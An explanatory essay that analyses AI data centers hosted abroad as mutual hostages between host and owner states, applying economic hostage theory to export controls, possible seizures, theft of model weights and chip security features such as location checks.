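# Hosted AI compute as a mutual hostage between host and owner states

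## What is hosted AI compute, and why call it a hostage?

Hosted AI compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence that is located in one country and depends on companies from another. An American firm may run a data center in Bahrain, or a Saudi firm may fill its own building with chips from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. Two governments have power over the same machines, since the local one can cut the electricity or send in the police and the supplier's government can stop further chip shipments. Control over these machines became a pressing question in May 2025, when the United States announced very large chip deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

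In economics, a hostage is something valuable that a party will lose if it breaks its promise, whether it pledged the thing on purpose or just left it exposed. Rulers once handed over relatives as security for a treaty. A billion dollars' worth of chips in a foreign country may serve a similar purpose, though nobody put them there for that reason.

### Chips, clusters and models

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic that AI models need. Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Topic Overview*, an introduction to the hardware by the research group Epoch AI. Large models need thousands of chips at once, so companies install them in clusters, which are large groups of chips in one place with a network fast enough for all of them to work on the same job. A data center is the building or buildings that house a cluster and its power and cooling. Epoch AI treats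 buildings less than about 10 km apart as one AI data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips, with more than 200 megawatts (MW) of capacity, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

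Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by processing enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of AI as an instrument of national power, describes training as intensive computation over long periods, typically in dedicated facilities. Inference is the use of a finished model, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Users notice delay, so companies have a reason to put inference near their customers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that training depends far less on location. Halting inference cuts off paying customers at once unless the company can reroute them to chips elsewhere, while halting training delays a model that nobody is using yet.

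Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable chips without paying for the training. Brookings therefore counts both weights and chips among the assets that could attract foreign intelligence services and disloyal insiders to an overseas site.

An export licence is government permission to ship controlled goods to a given country or buyer. Tavenner recounts in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the United States began in 2022 to limit sales of top-end AI chips to China and certain other countries it regards as a security concern. The aim, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from the Georgetown University research center CSET, is to "prevent adversaries from developing advanced AI capabilities." The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the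 controls, and Kondi (2026) notes in *Covert Compute* that they cover chips made with American inputs and technology. This coverage matters because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that American firms design.

Smuggling gives Washington a reason to watch sales to third countries as well. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The United States had already banned chip exports to the Middle East before the May 2025 deals, so it could offer exceptions in the negotiations. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* traces much of Washington's leverage in those negotiations to the ban.

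### Host state, owner state and operator

The host state is the state where the data center is located. The owner state is the home state of the companies that own the chips or the models, which in most current cases is the United States. The operator is the company that runs the data center. Its interests may differ from those of both states, because it mostly wants busy machines and paying customers, while either government may at some point want the machines idle.

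Operators often answer to two legal systems. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains the two principles behind this. The territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction over conduct on its soil, and the nationality principle gives it jurisdiction over its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. An American cloud company operating in Abu Dhabi is therefore under both Emirati and American jurisdiction. Jurisdiction alone doesn't give a state control, which depends on the government's power to enforce its legal claim, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

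To see how often the two claims overlap, Richardson and colleagues collected public reports on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% by value. These shares are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, and they predate the Gulf deals. Even so, they give reason to doubt that a country controls all the data centers inside its borders.

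The same gap between where companies are headquartered and where their operations are located runs through the rest of the AI supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, linked companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam had the reverse pattern, with its companies linked to one position and its territory to four. They warn that neither connection alone establishes government control.

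Who owns the chips matters at least as much as who operates them, because the owner loses money if the host seizes them. In the simplest arrangement, a company from the owner state owns and runs the site. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has data centers of this kind in the UAE and Bahrain. The arrangement is also common among close allies. Canada has committed $2 billion to "sovereign" AI infrastructure, but another article in Just Security observes that American cloud providers subject to American law still operate key facilities there. If a host seized such a site, the American company and its shareholders would bear the loss.

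Saudi Arabia is a different case. Humain, a Saudi company, plans up to 500 MW of capacity with several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, beginning with 18,000, according to project records that Epoch AI compiled. When a host company buys the chips outright, the host state gains little by seizing them, since the loss would fall on its own firm. The United States then has only future sales and its concern about who uses the chips at stake, while Saudi Arabia has more to lose because Saudi money has gone into machines that Humain cannot replace without American permission. In such a case, "owner state" is a loose term for the state whose companies design the chips and supply the models.

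The planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi mixes the two arrangements. The Emirati company G42 is to build it and operate it with several American companies. According to press reports in 2025, G42 would receive a fifth of an annual allowance of 500,000 chips and the American companies the rest. Just Security noted soon afterwards that G42 might end up owning the entire cluster, with the American companies holding exclusive rights to rent their portion. That would considerably change what is held hostage, because a tenant that loses access loses computing time, and perhaps control of its model weights, but no hardware of its own. Renting is also normal in the industry, where most developers of frontier (the most advanced) models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

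### How much compute stands where, and what it is worth

Most AI compute is not hosted abroad. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Drawing on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. An earlier count, which used a list of known clusters instead of trade data, gave a similar result, with about three-quarters in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. That list covered only 10–20% of world capacity, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes the data, but it is some reassurance that two such different methods agree on the American share.

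Those figures show where AI compute is located. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located.

About 18% of AI compute is located outside the United States and China. That is the most that all of today's potential hosts together could threaten, and part of it belongs to host companies, so it is not an American asset. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and argue that even a single-digit share of world supply would likely allow its holder to do real harm, provided the threat to switch it off was credible. Their argument seems plausible while chips are scarce, but it would weaken if the owner's companies had spare capacity at home.

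The same study models the finances of an illustrative 100 MW data center, which is large but below the scale of current frontier training. It values such a site in the United States at roughly $10 billion over its life cycle. This figure is not the construction cost. It is the sum of twelve years of cash flow and an estimate of what the business would still be worth at the end, with future money discounted at about 6% a year. At full operation, the site initially earns nearly $200 million a month. The study treats revenue as much less certain than costs, since nobody knows what an hour of chip time will sell for in 2032. It values a site in the UAE about 3.5% higher than an American one, before any allowance for the 2026 war with Iran.

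Computing equipment, mostly chips, accounts for about 80% of capital spending on current data centers, according to Bank of America research that the study cites. The rest goes to land, buildings, cooling and electrical systems. The computing equipment also ages fastest, and the model assumes new chips every four years. A cluster would therefore start losing value as soon as a host seized it, and the host would need the owner state's suppliers or others to replace the aging equipment.

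### The two exposures

The owner state becomes exposed once its companies' equipment is in place. Just Security wrote that if the Gulf governments concluded that Washington was not keeping its side of the bargain, or that AI had become too important to leave in foreign hands, they could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers, or try to seize control of the chips. Brookings points to quieter means, namely the host's legal powers to compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations. It also expects hosts to gain "structural leverage" over American decisions if much of the industry comes to depend on sites that are costly to move. Phillips-Robins and colleagues likewise argue that a host will find it easier to regulate and bargain with a company that has sunk capital in its territory than with one that serves it from another continent. The equipment also faces dangers that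 a host's promises cannot prevent. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain.

The host state is exposed because its chips will age and its models will fall behind without updates, and both usually come from the owner state's companies. The United States can limit or withdraw export licences for chips, and it has shown that it can restrict models too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access without notice. American customers lost the models too, so the measure also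 harmed the United States. Still, a government that had spent billions on a data center to run such models would have had reason to reconsider how much it controlled.

This mutual exposure could steady the relationship, because each government would lose something valuable by breaking its word. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) takes a related view of the Gulf deals, describing them as a way to tie partners to one camp's technology. The exposure could instead invite extortion, because each government can threaten the other's assets whenever it wants better terms.

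Few writers have explicitly described hosted compute as a hostage. The closest recent work is probably *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which draws on the theory of credible commitments, promises that others believe because keeping them will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. The paper considers collateral and, more speculatively, escrow, in which a third party holds an asset that the depositor forfeits by breaking a promise. But its subject is how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, not data centers on foreign soil. Policy studies of the Gulf deals and of overseas siting discuss leverage and dependence, but mostly without the formal theory. Much of the case for treating clusters as hostages therefore rests on ideas that economists and political scientists developed for other assets,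 applied to agreements less than two years old.

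## How does an exchange of hostages make promises believable?

No court can force a powerful government to keep its word, so other states can rely on its promise only if it has its own reasons to keep it. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Schelling describes the same problem in a kidnapping. The kidnapper would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have no reason to stay silent. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, do something incriminating while the kidnapper watches. The prisoner benefits from giving the kidnapper this power over him, because otherwise the kidnapper would not believe his promise.

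Schelling saw a company's legal liability the same way. Being open to lawsuits helps a company borrow money and sign contracts, even though it looks like a burden, because few would lend to or deal with a company that nobody could sue. Giving a hostage likewise helps a ruler make promises that others will believe.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), Schelling applies the idea to nuclear weapons. Each superpower could destroy the other's cities, so each held the other's population hostage even though those people never left home. He calls this "a total exchange of all conceivable hostages." A hostage therefore doesn't have to be in the holder's possession, as long as the holder can harm it. Washington's control over replacement chips could likewise make Humain's data centers a hostage.

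### How large the hostage must be

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, analyzes hostages with a two-player game. One player decides whether to trust the other, who then decides whether to honor that trust. Without a hostage, the first player expects betrayal and refuses to deal, although both would gain from an honest deal. Raub adds an earlier step in which the second player can pledge something he will lose if he betrays the first.

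Suppose the owner state is deciding whether to license chips for a host state that has promised not to pass them on to China. The host would earn 60 by keeping its promise and 100 by breaking it. If it has pledged a hostage that it values at K, breaking the promise earns it only 100 − K. The hostage must therefore be worth at least 40 to the host, and slightly more if the host is to strictly prefer keeping its promise. This threshold is the host's temptation, the extra amount it would earn by cheating. A very large deal may need only a small hostage if cheating would add little to the host's earnings. The owner's possible losses don't affect the threshold.

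Punishment is rarely certain. If the owner punishes a breach only with probability p, the host can expect 100 − pK from cheating, so the hostage's value K must be at least 40/p. That is 80 when p is 0.5 and 400 when p is 0.1. Smuggled chips are hard to trace, so a promise about smuggling would need a hostage worth several times what the host could gain by breaking it.

The host might also lose its hostage without cheating, perhaps because a private firm diverted the chips without the government's knowledge. If the chance of this is q, an honest host can expect to earn 60 − qK, and the hostage must be worth at least 40/(p − q). With p at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the minimum rises from 80 to 100. The same risk limits how much the host will agree to pledge. If the host could earn 30 without any deal, it will refuse a hostage worth more than 300, because it could then expect less than 30 from honesty.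 If q rises to 0.3, a hostage must be worth at least 200 to keep the host honest, but the host will not pledge more than 100, so no hostage can make the promise believable.

Raub's earlier article, *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust* (2004), develops a fuller model of this kind, in which things can go wrong even when everyone behaves honestly. He found that the hostage needs an upper limit only because of this risk, since honest parties who never lost their hostages could safely pledge anything.

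### Binding, compensating and signalling

A hostage discourages betrayal by giving its giver more to lose. Raub identifies two other effects. A hostage can compensate the injured party, if the holder gets to keep it, and it can signal the giver's intentions. His example is a firm that pays to train a new employee, who may then leave for a better offer. A contract requiring the employee to repay part of the training costs if he leaves gives him a reason to stay and compensates the firm if he doesn't. Buying a house near the office also gives him a reason to stay, because moving again would be expensive, but the firm gets nothing from the house if he leaves.

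The firm may also learn something about the employee's plans from the house purchase. Someone who expects an offer from another city has more to lose by settling down, so the people who buy nearby are mostly those who mean to stay. Raub shows that a hostage works as a signal only if a reliable party loses less by giving it than an unreliable one would. A host state might send such a signal by rebuilding its public services around American AI models, since a government that secretly planned to switch to Chinese suppliers would lose more by doing so. Spending that both kinds of government could afford equally easily would not signal their plans.

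Raub reports that compensation strongly affected trust and cooperation in laboratory experiments, including those in *Hostages as a commitment device* (Raub and Keren, 1993). The trusting party should never need compensation if the hostage is large enough to rule out cheating, but people may doubt that it will bind the other player, or simply want protection against bad luck.

The economist Oliver Williamson gave another reason for compensation. He argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983), and at greater length in his book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), that businesses use hostages more widely than economists had recognized. In his model, a producer must buy specialized equipment before it knows whether the customer will take the product. If the customer cancels, the producer is left with equipment that nobody else needs.

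Round numbers in Williamson's formulas illustrate the effect. The equipment costs 10 and making the product costs another 30. By the delivery date, the product may be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the customer, with every value equally likely, and competition keeps the producer's expected profit at zero. Without a hostage, the price is 50. The customer accepts half the time, and the producer's margin of 20 on those sales just covers the equipment on average. Now suppose the customer forfeits 10 to the producer whenever it cancels. The price falls to 40, and the customer accepts whenever the product is worth more than 30, the cost of making it. Pledging the hostage raises the customer's expected gain from 12.5 to 14.5, even though the customer sometimes loses the hostage.

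If the producer instead gets nothing from the forfeited 10, it has to charge about 45.5, and the customer's expected gain drops to 10.8, less than with no hostage. In Williamson's basic model, the most efficient hostage is therefore one that the holder values in full, and a deposit of money would seem ideal.

### What the hostage is worth to its holder

When the hostage is money, the holder may want to keep it. Williamson worried that a producer might provoke the customer into cancelling, seize on a technicality, or claim to have bought equipment that it never bought. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives the example of a rice sale. A deposit protects the seller if the buyer refuses delivery, but it also gives the seller a reason to keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer instead leaves his eldest son with the seller, the buyer still has a strong reason to pay, but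 the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy.

The earlier example can show when a holder will invent a breach. Suppose the owner state holds a hostage that the host values at 80, and the owner gains 40 from the agreement as long as it lasts. If the owner seized the hostage, it would lose another 20 through retaliation and damage to its reputation. An owner that falsely accuses the host to justify a seizure therefore gives up 60, so it will do this only if the hostage is worth more than 60 to it. An owner that values the hostage at 80, as the host does, gains 20 by lying, while one that values it at 40 loses 20.

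A hostage should therefore be valuable to its giver and worthless to its holder, but Williamson accepted this rule only under certain conditions. He imagined a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one abroad to prove his good faith. Williamson advised him to send the ugly one, because the other court would be less tempted to keep her. The rule works when the hostage only has to show that the giver is reliable, or when the main danger is that the holder will falsely claim a breach. It works less well when the holder has made an expensive investment and needs compensation, as the producer did.

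A hostage that is worthless to its holder has another weakness, which is that the holder may be unwilling to harm it. Friedman retells an example from a biography of William Marshal, a regent of England, written soon after his death. In the 12th century, King Stephen was fighting Matilda, the previous king's daughter, for the English crown, and William's father John held Newbury Castle for her. John offered to surrender if no relief came within three days, and Stephen took the young William as security. John used the time to bring in supplies and hire troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William.

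Stephen had overestimated how much William's life meant to John. He was also in a weak position once John broke his word, because killing the boy would not win Stephen the castle. Schelling's essay describes the general problem that once a threat has failed to deter, the person who made it usually has nothing to gain by carrying it out. If everyone can see this in advance, the threat may not deter anyone. Raub's models leave this problem out because they assume that a player who betrays the other automatically loses the hostage.

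A hostage with some value to its holder makes punishment more believable. In the example, an owner whose partner has broken the agreement has already lost the 40 that the agreement was worth. It would lose another 20 by seizing the hostage, so it will carry out the punishment if the hostage is worth more than 20 to it. The hostage should also be worth less than 60 to the owner, so that a false accusation is not rewarded. The table shows the implications for hostages of the minimum size, ignoring wrongful losses.

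| Chance that the owner punishes a breach | Minimum value of the hostage to the host | Owner's valuation, as a share of the host's |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 40 | 50% to 100% |
| 1 in 2 | 80 | 25% to 75% |
| 1 in 4 | 160 | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 400 | 5% to 15% |

As breaches become harder to detect, the hostage has to be larger, and the range of safe valuations narrows. A deposit of money would be safe if the owner could detect every breach but dangerous if it missed most of them.

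Chips in a cluster that keep running after a seizure are like a deposit, because the host can use them or rent them out. Chips that stop working without the owner's cooperation are more like William Marshal. The host would be less tempted to seize them, but its threat to seize them would also be less believable unless it had another reason to follow through, such as protecting its reputation.

### Money already spent

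Money a government has already spent on a project doesn't bind it to its promises, though governments often cite such spending as proof of commitment. Suppose the host in the example has already spent 200 on buildings and power lines. Subtracting 200 from both outcomes leaves it with −140 if it keeps its promise and −100 if it breaks it, so cheating still pays 40 more. The host's commitment depends on what it can still lose. If the buildings would earn 50 more with a continuing supply of American chips than without one, and a breach would end the supply, the host has a hostage worth 50, which exceeds the 40 it would gain by cheating. Earnings above what an investment would make in its best alternative use are called quasi-rents, and they also give the other side something to extort.

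The political scientist James Fearon made a similar distinction for international crises in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by making public commitments that voters will punish them for abandoning. They incur sunk costs whatever they do next, but incur the costs of tied hands only if they fail to follow through. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) recounts that tying hands was also Schelling's answer to the problem the United States faced after 1945 of convincing other countries that it would go to war to defend distant interests.

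Fearon found that leaders in his model never bluff, whether they tie their hands or spend money up front. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this also raises the risk of war, since a leader who cannot back down may end up in a fight. In his model, money already spent can still show that a government cares about the outcome, because one that cared little would not have spent it, but it doesn't change what the government wants to do afterwards.

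Slantchev objected that military moves fit both categories, since mobilizing troops costs money and may also make backing down more painful. Data centers also fit both. The money spent on construction is gone, but the owner of a working site can still lose the site's future income, and the size of the hostage depends on that income.

The hostage also loses value over time because chips age quickly. A cluster might be worth 100 to its owner and lose a quarter of its original value every year. If the owner could gain 40 by breaking its promise, and the host were certain to punish a breach, the cluster would deter the owner for a little over two years. After that, the owner would do better by breaking its promise, unless new chips had arrived. When the owner's companies buy the chips themselves, keeping the promise to supply chips therefore helps to secure that promise in future, because each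 shipment gives the host a new hostage. A supplier that stopped sending chips would gradually have less to lose by breaking its promises.

### Disputed breaches and unequal hostages

A hostage can secure a promise only if both sides can tell when the promise has been broken. In Schelling's example, the American agency that managed Marshall Plan aid to Europe announced in 1950 that countries with sound policies would get larger allotments and the rest would get smaller ones. But it had not yet decided what each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone, and few found the announcement believable.

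Vague terms can also lead the holder to punish a party that has done nothing wrong. In the formula for the minimum hostage, 40/(p − q), vagueness lowers p and raises q, and both changes make the required hostage larger. Schelling advised attaching the penalty to something visible, even if it was not quite what the parties cared about. An employer who can't catch thieves may treat a certain loss of stock as proof of theft. An agreement on AI chips could similarly require a host to account for every chip at a site, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can establish who ultimately benefits from the computing. Such a rule will still sometimes punish the innocent.

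Schelling also recommended dividing large threats into small ones. Cutting off all aid to an ally would hurt the donor too, so the ally may not believe the threat, but the donor could plausibly make a small cut for each misuse of funds. The same approach works with promises. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may both be afraid to pay first. If they contribute in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time. Chip exports can be divided this way because they arrive in batches, and a government can delay one batch without ending the whole arrangement.

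Each side's hostage must be worth more to it than what it could gain by breaking the agreement, but the two hostages don't have to be equal. Suppose one state could gain 40 by breaking an agreement and the other could gain 90. If they exchange hostages worth 60 each, only the first state would lose more than it gained by breaking the agreement. Comparing the dollar value of the assets that the United States and a Gulf state have exposed is therefore a poor guide to whether either will keep its word. Losing a $10 billion cluster would hurt an American company, but the US government might accept the loss if it believed national security was at stake.

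Another complication is that the party making the promise may not own the hostage. When a host seizes an American company's chips, the seizure hurts the US government only as much as it cares about the company's shareholders. The host has to guess how much that is, just as Stephen had to guess how much John cared about his son. Schelling considered this uncertainty the main drawback of exchanging hostages. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he doesn't secretly dislike her.

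### Pledges and accidental exposure

Businesses can exchange hostages without a formal handover. Williamson describes businesses that protect a trading relationship by each investing in equipment to serve the other. Each keeps its own equipment, but if the relationship ends, both are left with capacity they can't easily use. His example is the Canadian oil industry, where Imperial supplied Shell with fuel in the Maritime provinces and received fuel from Shell in Montreal. Canadian competition investigators thought such swaps restrained competition. Williamson answered that they could make long-term supply more reliable, because each refiner depended on the other, though he accepted that the same swap might do both.

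Such an arrangement has the advantage that neither side holds a deposit it might want to steal. In a 1986 article, *Reciprocity, Bilateralism, and Economic "Hostages"*, Yarbrough and Yarbrough extended the idea of economic hostages to trade agreements between states. The idea suits trade agreements because they too must largely enforce themselves. Hosted compute only partly resembles these cases. A host's dependence on future chips gives the owner state nothing to seize, but the host's police could seize the owner's cluster, which may be useful to whoever takes it.

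Hosted compute also differs from a medieval hostage because hardly anyone has deliberately pledged it. American companies put chips abroad for electricity, capital and customers. Schelling noticed that people can likewise become "inadvertent hostages" by being in the wrong place. He suggested that the families of American soldiers in Europe may have demonstrated American commitment more persuasively than the soldiers did.

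An asset exposed by accident can still bind its owner. In Raub's arithmetic, the giver's motives make no difference once it has something to lose, so the employee who buys a house near the office is bound even if he only wanted a shorter commute. But the parties to a deliberate pledge normally agree on which promise it secures, what counts as a breach and when the giver gets the hostage back. They can also choose a hostage large enough to outweigh the temptation to break the promise. With an exposed cluster, business decisions determine the size of the hostage, and there may be no agreed terms. Without them, a host could threaten the cluster over chip deliveries one year and over an arms sale or a border dispute the next, and the owner would have no agreed way to earn its release.

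## What could a host state do with the owner's clusters?

A host's mildest option is to make a foreign cluster more expensive to run. A site that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so raising its electricity price by 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $44 million a year. That is less than 2% of revenue for the illustrative site that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled, which initially earns nearly $200 million a month. The host would collect the money if it owned the power company, and it could reverse the increase by decree. It could also deny hostile intent by saying that it was following the example of American governors, some of whom, Brookings notes, are turning to new taxes on data centers' energy use in response to local opposition. The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues that investors have given too little attention to the chance that a host will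 change its tax, energy or security rules once they can no longer move the asset.

A host could also demand inspections or require the operator to take on a local partner. The owner's companies would lose some secrecy to inspections, or some profit and control to a partner. The host would gain people who know how to run the site, and they would keep that knowledge even if the host later dropped the requirement. Both demands look like ordinary regulation. New limits on moving data across borders could do more damage because, as Conventus Law points out, cloud services often depend on such transfers. A Gulf site that could no longer exchange data with customers in India would lose them, even though its machines still worked.

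Rationing electricity is more costly for the owner. If revenue fell in proportion to power, cutting the supply by a quarter would cost the 100 MW site nearly $50 million a month. The host would free up electricity for other users, and it could restore the supply within hours. During a hot summer, the owner might never find out whether the shortage was real. An owner that can't tell a real shortage from a deliberate threat will seldom punish the host for either, so a promise to supply power needs a larger hostage to back it than a promise not to seize the site.

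The host might also stop the owner from taking its chips home. Most of the money in a data center goes into computing equipment, much of which can be moved. Brookings observes that standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle. An owner that expected trouble could ship them out unless the host refused customs clearance. The machines would keep running, so the owner would lose nothing at first, but it could no longer escape the dispute by removing its equipment. The host would gain time to make other demands. It could blame paperwork for a few weeks, but not plausibly for a year, and it could lift the ban at any time.

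A shutdown order would cost the owner all of the site's revenue, minus the savings on electricity. The host would gain only leverage over the owner, and it would lose taxes and any services that its own hospitals and ministries ran there. The host could cite fire safety or a security threat, but this excuse would become less convincing as the weeks passed. It could let the site restart, though customers who had moved elsewhere might not come back.

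The host could seize the machines themselves, much as Russia took over leased foreign aircraft in 2022. The owner would lose the equipment, the future income from it and perhaps model weights. The host could hardly present this as routine regulation. It could return the site later, but the owner would have to check every server for tampering and would probably not build there again.

### What a seized cluster is worth to the host

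Part of the 100 MW site's value to its owner depends on chips that the owner has yet to install. A host that seized the site would get only the chips already there. If those chips were two years from replacement, they could bring in at most about $4.8 billion at the initial rate, before running costs. Actual revenue would probably be much lower, because American customers would leave and others might fear American retaliation.

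Withholding spare chips would probably be a weak defense against seizure, because a lack of spares would not stop the cluster quickly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, a host with 100,000 seized chips would lose about 450 a year and could keep the rest working by taking parts from idle servers. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and the rate does not cover cooling equipment, power supplies or network switches.

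Running the cluster well would be harder. Nvidia warns customers that one overheated chip, misconfigured driver or subtle hardware fault can slow work across a large cluster. The host would also have to replace the cloud company's software for assigning machines to customers, and it would lose Nvidia's technical support. The difficulty would depend on who ran the site before. If G42 already operated it, the host would have experienced staff immediately. A site that Amazon ran with its own engineers might sit idle for months.

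The host would also need models to run. It could use openly released ones, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek's, without anyone's permission, but it would need the weights to run the most advanced American models.

### Theft of model weights

A company that serves a model from a foreign site normally has to put a full copy of the weights there, so keeping training at home and sending only inference abroad doesn't protect them. A host could take the weights in a seizure. It could also copy them while the site keeps running, by pressuring local staff, using its legal powers or getting physical access to the servers, and the owner might never notice.

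*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a visit to a G42 data center in late 2024. Representatives of G42 and Microsoft said its security matched typical American commercial standards. The visitors found no evidence to the contrary, but they questioned whether commercial security anywhere would be good enough against states as AI advances. CSIS also points out that people can use AI chips remotely, so somebody could divert computing power without removing any chips.

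Encryption only partly protects model weights from the host state. An operator can encrypt the stored weights and keep the key in another country, which would protect them if police took over a site after it had powered down. But the chips have to work with decrypted weights while the model is running, so protection then depends on the security of the chips.

Model weights make a poor hostage because they are as useful to the thief as to the owner. The host also can't convincingly give them back, since nobody could verify that it had deleted every copy. But their value falls quickly. Egan (2025) reports in *Global Compute and National Security* that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a theft, someone could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the original compute. Egan recommends keeping frontier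 training in the United States and its closest allies while offering other partners less advanced compute, which would leave less worth stealing at most foreign sites.

### Making seized chips less useful

Engineers have proposed several features that would bring a cluster closer to being useless to the host, though the host could still stop the owner from using it.

Location checks use a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with its own secret key. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within four milliseconds can't be more than about 400 km away. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. The checks work only once the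 chips are installed and connected, so they would miss a theft during shipping. An operator could also delay the replies to hide a chip's location, or take control of one of the servers to fake it.

These checks would make it harder for a host to sell seized chips to China, but would do little to stop a host from keeping them. Chips running in their original building would pass every location check, and a check can detect a violation without shutting the chips down.

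Physical checks can also give false alarms during a dispute. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that American officials pick chips at random and ask the operator to deliver them to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours, to show that nobody has smuggled them away. If a host had frozen all equipment in place, an honest operator would fail this test.

Remote disabling would let the owner stop the chips with a command, but the host could cut the site's outside connections before the command arrived. Run permissions avoid this problem because a chip would stop unless it received regular approval. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes one version, offline licensing, proposed by the research organization RAND, in which a chip needs a special licence to operate. RAND's other proposal would restrict the chips' network connections so that nobody could combine them into very large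 clusters. A host that seized the chips could still use them for small jobs, but not to train an advanced model.

The longer each permission lasted, the more a host could gain by seizing the site. With 30-day permissions, a host that took the 100 MW site could earn at most about $200 million before the chips stopped. With daily permissions, it could earn less than $7 million. The owner would lose the same site in either case. This assumes that the host's engineers could not bypass the lock, though they would have physical access to the chips and plenty of time to try.

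### Products and bills in late 2026

Nvidia says its chips have no such lock. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market, contained a hidden means of access. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that the regulator also demanded documents. Nvidia's security chief responded that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that the company's chips have backdoors or kill switches and argues that they never should. The post warns that hackers could exploit a built-in switch and that customers would lose trust in American technology. It cites the precedent of the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

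Nvidia has since released monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence. Customers choose whether to install it, and Nvidia says the software can't change how the chips operate. It collects data on temperature, power use and errors. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also check that nobody has altered the built-in software. An owner could use this check to inspect a site after a host returned it, but it would help little during a seizure because the host could remove the program. Avellar and Grunewald add that Nvidia is developing location checks based on signal delays, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

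The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for advanced chips before export. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted several methods, including site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and signal checks. An August 2025 version, also posted by the committee, would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement on chips before they are exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would not cover chips already installed abroad unless they were later transferred.

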